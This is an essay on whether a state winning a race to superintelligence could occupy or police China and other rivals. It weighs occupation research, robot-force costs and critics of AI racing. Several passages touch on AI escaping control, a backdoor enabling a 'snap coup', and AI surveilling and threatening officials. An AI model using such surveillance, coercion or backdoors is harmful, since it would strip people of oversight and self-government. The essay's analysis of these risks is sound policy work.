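Human occupiers have mostly done badly. Edelstein (2004), in *Occupational Hazards*, examined 24 military occupations since 1815. He counted only cases where the occupier intended to give the territory back, so he left out colonies, annexations, wartime conquests such as Germany's occupation of France, United Nations missions and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He judged an occupation successful if it secured the occupier's interests long after the troops left and achieved enough to justify its cost. Seven succeeded, four had mixed results and 13 failed.

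Six of the seven successes came at the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War. The seventh was the occupation of France after Napoleon's defeat. Occupiers that sought only security did no better than those that also tried to remake the country's politics and economy. Of the seven occupations in the first group, one succeeded and one had mixed results, while nine of the 17 in the second group succeeded at least partly. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance. Still, these cases give no reason to expect an easy occupation when the victor wants only to ban certain laboratories.

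Edelstein thinks occupations usually need years to succeed, but that the local population and the occupier both lose patience in that time. The occupation of Japan lasted almost seven years and began with 450,000 troops. He found that people tolerate foreign troops for longer if they need help to rebuild, if they and the occupier fear the same enemy, and if they believe the occupier will leave. Of the 13 occupations whose populations needed no help with rebuilding, 11 failed. Five of the seven whose populations wanted help succeeded. Edelstein calls his judgements subjective, but doubts that changing a few marginal cases would change the overall pattern. His later book covers 26 cases and, according to the Cato Institute's *Occupational Hazards*, also finds that success takes a long and massive commitment, which provokes nationalist resistance abroad and discontent at home.

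A victor could instead install a new government and withdraw. Downes and Monten's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* compares every twentieth-century case in which outsiders did this with similar countries whose governments no outsider had replaced. On average, the countries with imposed governments gained little democracy, whether or not the outsider was itself a democracy. A fuller version of the study, *Forced to Be Free?*, covers 70 cases and finds that even sponsoring elections achieves little unless the country is already fairly rich and homogeneous and has some experience of representative government. China is much richer than Afghanistan, and more than 90% of its people are Han Chinese, but it has almost no such experience. On this evidence, the elections that follow the coup in "AI 2027" might be more likely to lead to democracy than Iraq's were, but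 less likely than West Germany's.

Imposed governments don't reliably do what they are told either, which would matter even to a victor that didn't care about democracy. Downes and O'Rourke, in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, find that imposing a new regime damages relations between the two states more often than it improves them. Downes (2023), in *Catastrophic Success*, draws on two centuries of cases and finds that imposing a regime makes civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely, and doesn't make conflict between the two states any less likely. Part of his explanation is that an imposed leader angers his own people if he pleases the foreign power, but the foreign power may turn on him if he pleases his own people.

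In *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007), the political scientist Patricia Sullivan tested a distinction close to Schelling's between brute force and coercion, using 122 wars and military interventions by major powers after 1945. Strong states failed more often when they needed the target to change its behaviour than when they could seize or destroy what they wanted. She argues that this is because strong states are good at predicting what it will take to destroy something but tend to underestimate how much an opponent will endure before it complies.

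All these studies have limits. States choose where to intervene, often in places already in trouble. Each study also defines success differently, so the failure rates can't be combined or turned into odds for China. And every occupier they cover depended on human soldiers.

### Twenty-eight million robots

In 1995, RAND analyst James Quinlivan studied how many soldiers and police it takes to keep order in a hostile population. His work, which drew on cases such as the British campaigns in Malaya and Northern Ireland, is the source of a well-known rule of thumb of 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. For China's 1.4 billion people, that would be 28 million. The robot factories in "AI 2027" eventually produce a million robots a month, so building a force of that size would take 28 months if each robot replaced one person, though this estimate changes a lot with the assumptions.

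| Assumption | Time to field the force |
|---|---|
| One million robots a month, no losses or other uses | 28 months |
| Output starts at one million a month and doubles every year | about 17 months |
| Half of the robots go to other work | 56 months |
| Each robot does the work of three people | about 9 months |
| 3% of the force breaks down or is destroyed each month | about 5 years |
| 4% of the force breaks down or is destroyed each month | never, because the force levels off at 25 million |

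Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to own and run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Running 28 million robots around the clock would cost $4.4 trillion a year at $18 an hour, several times the American defence budget, but about $245 billion at $1 an hour, which the US could easily afford. Whether the US could afford to rule China with robots may therefore depend more on how cheaply they can be made than on how intelligent they are.

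The ratio of 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants is itself doubtful. Jeffrey Friedman tested it in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011), using 171 campaigns since the First World War. He found that denser forces did somewhat better, but that 20 per 1,000 was not a threshold and troop numbers were a poor predictor of who would win. The occupation of Japan supports his findings. The 450,000 occupying troops amounted to about six per 1,000 Japanese and met almost no violence, although the country could have fought on. The emperor had told his people to surrender, and the Americans kept him on the throne.

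Robots would also have different strengths from soldiers. They wouldn't sleep, and they could speak every dialect and remember every face. A swarm of small drones might do the work of a checkpoint without soldiers. But a good part of a patrol's work is persuading shopkeepers to talk to it, and people might tell a foreign machine even less than they would tell a foreign soldier. Still, the calculation shows that if robots become as good and as plentiful as they are in "AI 2027", a shortage of troops won't protect a defeated country from occupation.

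### Why the old record might not apply

The best reason to set Edelstein's results aside is his definition of success, which weighs what an occupation achieved against its costs. Lower costs would turn some of the occupations he counts as failures into successes, even if they achieved nothing more. The US left Haiti in 1934, after 19 years, because no foreign threat justified staying and conditions there were getting worse. A cheap garrison of robots, with no soldiers to lose, might have stayed indefinitely. Voters would also mind losing machines much less than they minded the deaths of soldiers in Iraq.

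Edelstein's sample also leaves out the colonial empires and the Soviet bloc, the occupiers that most resemble a ruthless machine state. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman argued that conquerors willing to be brutal have extracted a great deal from modern industrial societies, as Nazi Germany did in Western Europe. The Soviet Union controlled most of Eastern Europe for more than 40 years, and lost it soon after Gorbachev decided not to use military force to keep it. Aschenbrenner fears a dictator's robotic police because machines would have no such reluctance to use force.

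AI might also deal with some of the causes of failure that Downes identifies. In a 2011 essay quoted in The Dish's *Regime Change Rarely Works* (2011), he writes that intervening states usually know little about the target's politics and often lack the will to stay, which encourages their opponents to keep fighting. An AI that had read every Chinese newspaper and intercepted every official's calls would know far more about China's politics than the Americans who arrived in Baghdad in 2003 knew about Iraq's. Robots could stay as long as someone supplied spare parts, and opponents who knew this might give up sooner.

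If the victor kept local collaborators, machines might make them more reliable. An AI could monitor an official's accounts and meetings and flag instructions he was slow to carry out, while robots protected him from angry compatriots. Shulman suggested that an AI with enough stolen information could threaten leaders one by one. A victor could do the same, and a few thousand senior officials are much easier to watch and threaten than 1.4 billion people. This seems the most plausible kind of rule by machine, since it needs far fewer robots and keeps the people who know how to run the trains, hospitals and tax offices in their jobs.

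### What the machines would leave to their owner

Another cause of failure Downes gives in the same passage is that regime change favours some groups and alienates others. More knowledge would help the victor predict who would be angry, but some people would still lose land, office or standing. The victor would have to decide whom to favour, however many robots it had, unless it let them govern in its place.

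A robot ordered to prevent forbidden AI research would also have to make smaller decisions, such as whether a university seminar on optimisation counts. Davidson and colleagues discuss a similar problem with AI that enforces a country's own laws. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote the rule, that person has too much power. A committee that interprets the rule could abuse its position, and an AI that follows only the text may act on a loophole nobody foresaw. They offer no firm answer beyond testing a huge number of unusual cases in advance. A court or a newspaper might notice a bad ruling at home, but people in a defeated country could complain only to the machines and their owner, and the owner might never learn that its policy had gone wrong.

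Surveillance would make false compliance harder, but people adapt to what their rulers can see. After the First World War, Allied troops occupied the Rhineland mainly to keep Germany from becoming powerful again. American soldiers met little of the hatred they expected. Meanwhile, the peace treaty barred Germany from having tanks or an air force, but it secretly trained tank crews and pilots in the Soviet Union. The last Allied troops left in 1930, and Hitler sent German troops into the Rhineland in 1936. Even robots stationed throughout Germany would have missed the training because it took place in another country. A ban on Chinese superintelligence would likewise have to cover Chinese engineers in Pakistan or Kazakhstan, so the victor would need those governments' cooperation or control over them.

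A victor's rule would also depend on whether the population accepted its authority. Edelstein found that occupations did better in countries that war had ruined, because people needed help and the old regime had nothing left to offer. Aschenbrenner and "AI 2027" describe victories that leave China almost intact. Such victories would be far more humane than ruinous ones, but they would leave a working country whose people had little reason to welcome an occupier. A victor that meant to enforce the ban forever also could not convincingly promise to leave. A common enemy might help it gain acceptance. Americans and Chinese could fear an uncontrolled AI as Americans and Japanese once feared the Soviet Union, although Chinese people might well see the victor's AI patrolling their streets as the uncontrolled one.

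A victor that was brutal enough could do without the population's acceptance if it only wanted people to stop doing something, but it would need that acceptance to get a democracy that freely chooses to be friendly, which is the outcome Amodei hopes for and the happier ending of "AI 2027" describes.

The victor's own citizens would also have reason to worry. A force of 28 million robots would be about 80 for every 1,000 Americans, four times what Quinlivan's rule of thumb would require to hold down the United States. Whoever commanded the occupation of China would therefore have more than enough machines for a coup in Washington. Davidson and colleagues recommend that no one person control enough military AI to stage a coup, and suggest that large groups of robots take orders only through a chain of human officers or with the approval of several people. These safeguards would make the force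 much safer for Americans, but they would also bring back officers who can refuse an order, so the occupation would again depend on people agreeing to continue it.

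## Papers that ask how a race to superintelligence ends

A robot army large enough to hold down China would also be large enough for a coup in Washington. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a broader version of that danger one of its three arguments against a race to superintelligence. Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, and Gideon Futerman of the University of Oxford were answering Aschenbrenner, Amodei and others who want the US to reach superintelligence first. Critics of racing have their own reasons to ask what the winner would do next, and a few do.

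### The assumptions behind a race

Katzke and Futerman grant for the sake of argument that superintelligence would defeat every army. They also assume that governments understand this and put their own survival first. These assumptions make a race look necessary, but Katzke and Futerman think they also make it disastrous.

If an American lead would cancel China's nuclear deterrent, China might attack American data centres and chip plants while it still could. It might use malware, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the US to escape this risk. China might not realise what is at stake, but then the US would have nobody to race. The US might keep its project secret, but the size of the data centres makes that unlikely. Or China might expect to win, but only if the race were so close that neither side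 had time to spare for safety.

There is little evidence that a race would lead to preventive war. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that were behind regularly attacked the leader, but players in a game don't face the consequences of a real war. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that such a war would happen, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. They think the risk would rise if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly, and they note that the US risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Weisiger thinks preventive war is unlikely if policymakers share his doubts about easy victories. Those doubts weaken the argument that racing could provoke a war, but they also remove most of the reason to race.

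The second danger is losing control of the AI. A system that could beat every army would be the worst one to lose control of. Katzke and Futerman also argue that the AI could give one country a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, because rivals would otherwise catch up or intervene. Fast improvement would leave the least time to learn how to control the AI. This argument depends partly on the first one, because if rivals wouldn't dare to attack, a country might build up a decisive lead more slowly and have more time for safety. Katzke and Futerman reply that slower advances would spread across borders and leave nobody far ahead.

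### The winner's own institutions

If an AI could defeat any foreign army, the people who controlled it could also defeat the rest of their own country. Control might rest with a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment, and Katzke and Futerman think American democracy would then depend on the goodwill and competence of whoever held it. Aschenbrenner expects the AI to put the constitution above its operators' orders, which might help. But a rushed, secret project would leave little time to work out the AI's principles and would give the public no say in them.

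Katzke and Futerman suspect that no institution could restrain so much power and that, if so, the best possible result might be "enlightened despotism". They conclude that liberal democracy would probably not survive an American victory. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, add that whoever controlled a superintelligence could carry out a "snap coup". An engineer or a foreign hacker might do this by planting a back door in the system.

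The US remained a democracy during its atomic monopoly, but that is weak evidence that it would remain one after winning a race to superintelligence. The machines that Aschenbrenner and Amodei fear could easily arrest a senator, which an atomic bomb cannot do. A better argument that democracy would survive is that the government could divide control of the AI among several people, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, although arranging this would take time and a race leaves less of it.

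The same danger would affect the losing country, though Katzke and Futerman don't pursue this. Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference would come from an elected American government. If a small group then seized power with the AI that had won the race, China would have given up its own projects in return for a promise from people who no longer governed. Katzke and Futerman discuss China as a rival that might attack, steal secrets or cooperate, but they don't discuss how anyone would treat its people after it lost.

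### How bad it would be to lose

Supporters of racing often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites an example from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. After the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment, the institute argued that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage.

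Katzke and Futerman think the two countries face a trust dilemma instead. Each would prefer that both hold back, and would race only if it expected the other to. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table, read in the usual order, reverses the last two figures, but the text makes the meaning clear.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back whenever it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do the same. They therefore believe inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

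The payoffs are invented, and the answer changes a great deal if two of them do.

| Assumption | How likely the other side must be to hold back |
|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman's payoffs | more than 11% |
| Racing alone is worth 9 instead of 2 | more than 50% |
| Being left behind is worth −20 instead of 0 | more than 72% |
| Both changes | more than 95% |
| Racing alone is worth 12 | no likelihood is high enough |

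A country's gain from racing alone depends on what it can do with its victory, and its loss from being left behind depends on how the winner treats it. Katzke and Futerman give reasons to think the gain is small, since the winner may lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also includes the size of the winner's advantage in a formal model, although the key variable is the harm from losing control. The paper finds that under certain conditions a moratorium is in a state's own interest.

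For the second number, Katzke and Futerman borrow from the realist school of international relations, which ranks being at a rival's mercy among the worst things that can happen to a state. In one of their examples, the US thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control and that holding back carries a 20% risk that China builds it. The US goes ahead because, in the model, Chinese dominance is as bad as an AI that threatens human survival. If the US thought Chinese dominance would be less than half as bad, it should hold back, provided that China were sure to keep control of its AI and the US had nothing else to gain by winning. The physicist Arthur Compton went further when discussing the fear that the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere. He said that slavery under the Nazis would be better than taking that chance.

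A credible promise of mild treatment could therefore make a race, and perhaps a war, less likely. In the war game, the countries that had fallen behind felt justified in attacking partly because they had no "preexisting treaty regarding other states' autonomy". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests such a treaty. Before anyone knows who will win, the US and China would each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins. Both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it.

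Aschenbrenner would wait to make his offer until the US clearly had the upper hand. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a timing that gives both sides a reason to sign, but they point out that the winner would have no incentive to share power afterwards. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* explains that countries that break a treaty usually lose trade and military partners. A country that had outgrown the rest of the world might not care. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might help governments make binding commitments, but add that this could also help them coerce one another.

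### "What happens next?"

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks directly about the aftermath of a race to superintelligence. The institute is a nonprofit that considers human extinction the default result of building superintelligence soon. Barnett and Scher's research agenda contains about 400 questions on four possible futures. They favour an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, followed by a worldwide halt.

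Another of the four futures is a US National Project, based on the ideas of Aschenbrenner and Amodei, in which the American government races to superintelligence and takes control of AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher think this is too dangerous to try, but their section "How does the project end?" lists what its planners would need to find out:

- What would a decisive advantage consist of? Would it be enough to destroy other countries' nuclear weapons and AI, and could they retaliate?
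- How capable would the AI have to be, and could the US aim for one particular strategic capability instead of full superintelligence?
- Could the US prevail without violence, by demonstrating its power, promising to share the benefits, or convincing others that AI is likely to escape control?
- Would propaganda and superhuman persuasion be enough? Would cyberattacks?
- What does the history of "international strong-arming" suggest about AI?
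- What would the new world order look like, and how could it avoid permanent authoritarian rule?
- What is the smallest amount of intervention in other countries that would keep the world stable?

Barnett and Scher answer none of these questions, which is reasonable in a research agenda, and they suggest leaving military strategy to the government. The last question is the closest to the problem of how to rule other countries. Its wording is useful because a planner trying to answer it would look for the lightest control that would work. Barnett and Scher offer AI surveillance as an example.

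They add that a successful project could leave this question "to future superintelligent AI systems". But the victor would have to start stopping rival projects at once, perhaps before it trusted its AI enough to let it design a world order. Somebody would also have to decide how stable the world should be. A one-in-1,000 chance each year that a hidden project causes a catastrophe adds up to about 10% over a century, and one in 10,000 to about 1%. To get the risk down to 1%, the victor might have to search many more offices and homes. A superintelligence might work out how many more, but somebody would still have to judge whether the extra safety was worth the intrusion.

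Barnett and Scher think that aiming for one particular capability might be much safer, because a less intelligent AI would be less likely to escape control. But an AI that could only find submarines and shoot down missiles couldn't watch over a foreign population or run its ministries, so a victor that took this route to overmatch would need more people to do that work.

### Stopping every other AI programme

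Amadori and colleagues sort experts' predictions about AI into three groups, one of which they call the dominance doctrine. They describe this doctrine without recommending it. It predicts, as Aschenbrenner does, that automated AI research will lead to overwhelming military power. The leader could then "forcibly stop all other AI programs", either by threatening its rivals or by attacking them, and keep its position permanently. Some adherents hope that diplomatic pressure from a coalition of democracies would be enough.

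Stopping AI programmes is a much smaller job than governing a country. The victor wouldn't need to collect taxes, run courts or choose a new government, and most people would never meet an inspector. But "all other AI programs" includes those in Britain, France, Japan and India, so the victor would have to police friendly countries as well as hostile ones.

The demand might not stay small, either. A country that couldn't build its own AI would have to buy it from the winner, and would come to depend on it for its hospitals, factories and army. The winner could then punish disobedience by slowing or cutting off the service, and might end up ruling indirectly almost by accident. Every government would see this coming and have another reason to keep a secret programme of its own. A single successful attack on the known laboratories therefore wouldn't make the winner's position permanent, because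 it would have to keep looking for secret programmes.

### From anarchy to hierarchy

Rendall and colleagues use the phrase "from anarchy to hierarchy" in its international relations sense. Anarchy means that no authority stands above states, not that there is chaos, and hierarchy means that there is such an authority. The paper takes the idea from the scholar Maurizio Tinnirello, discusses it in one sentence and never describes how a hierarchy led by humans would work.

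They do notice the difficulty in Aschenbrenner's plan to negotiate from strength, writing, "It is not clear just how this was to work." The US would have to frighten Beijing into accepting its safety rules, or disarm China and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses, and they think either could be a "tall order". They also doubt that the Trump administration cares much about safety rules. They don't ask who would govern China after an overthrow.

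Overmatch wouldn't produce every kind of hierarchy. In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), the political scientist David Lake argued that a dominant state has authority over others when they accept its right to command, usually because it gives them order and security in return. A victor with invincible drones could punish any country it chose, but to have authority in Lake's sense, it would also have to provide something the others valued enough to make them obey willingly.

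The winner might also decide that ruling others wasn't worth the trouble. War wastes resources even against a weak opponent, and an opponent that is easy to beat is usually no threat, so a dominant country might get richer by trading. This is a good reason to doubt that every winner would want an empire. It is a less convincing reason to think a winner would leave other countries' AI programmes alone, since a weak country that built its own superintelligence might not stay weak. If the winner also expected to gain the resources of the solar system, the resources lost in a war on Earth might look small.

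### Whether the critics need an answer

Mateusz makes the most direct complaint about the missing plan in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a post he wrote at Convergence Analysis. He writes that supporters of racing mostly "do not discuss specific measures" for using a lead, though he finds Amodei somewhat more specific. Like Weisiger, he cites the American failures in Afghanistan and Iraq, and he adds Vietnam. He also notes that the US didn't bomb Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s to stop a rival from catching up. He argues that there is no point in racing for an advantage if the US wouldn't use it.

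Mateusz overstates his case when he calls all three wars abject failures, since the US did remove Saddam Hussein. His example of North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal, is weaker still. Its people drive off visitors with Stone Age weapons, but India forbids visits and has little to gain from subduing them, and Mateusz concedes that such factors matter. His doubts also apply mainly to a lead smaller than the decisive one he thinks racing advocates have in mind. That decisive lead would let the US impose its values on other countries without unacceptable moral harm, so a country that had it would, by definition, already have solved the problem of ruling.

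Critics can fairly reply that they don't need a plan for the aftermath. If a race will probably end in nuclear war, an uncontrolled AI or an American dictatorship, it is a bad idea whatever the winner plans to do with China. The people who recommend winning should explain what they would do afterwards, and Barnett and Scher have already listed the questions. This reply works as long as the risks are large. If engineers learned to control superintelligence and Congress found a way to share the power, whether to race would depend much more on what victory was worth and how the loser would live.

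The critics' own proposals also require somebody to impose terms. Barnett and Scher think a worldwide halt might have to last for decades. They rate the risk of a bad political order becoming permanent as medium under a halt and high under a US National Project. Katzke and Futerman hope that the fear of conflict "may be enforcement enough". The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom they quote, would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike. A group of countries that had accepted the same limits would have a better claim to enforce them than a lone victor. But if Iran or North Korea refused to join, the group would still need inspectors and a plan for what to do after an airstrike, and it would have to keep watching for new data centres.
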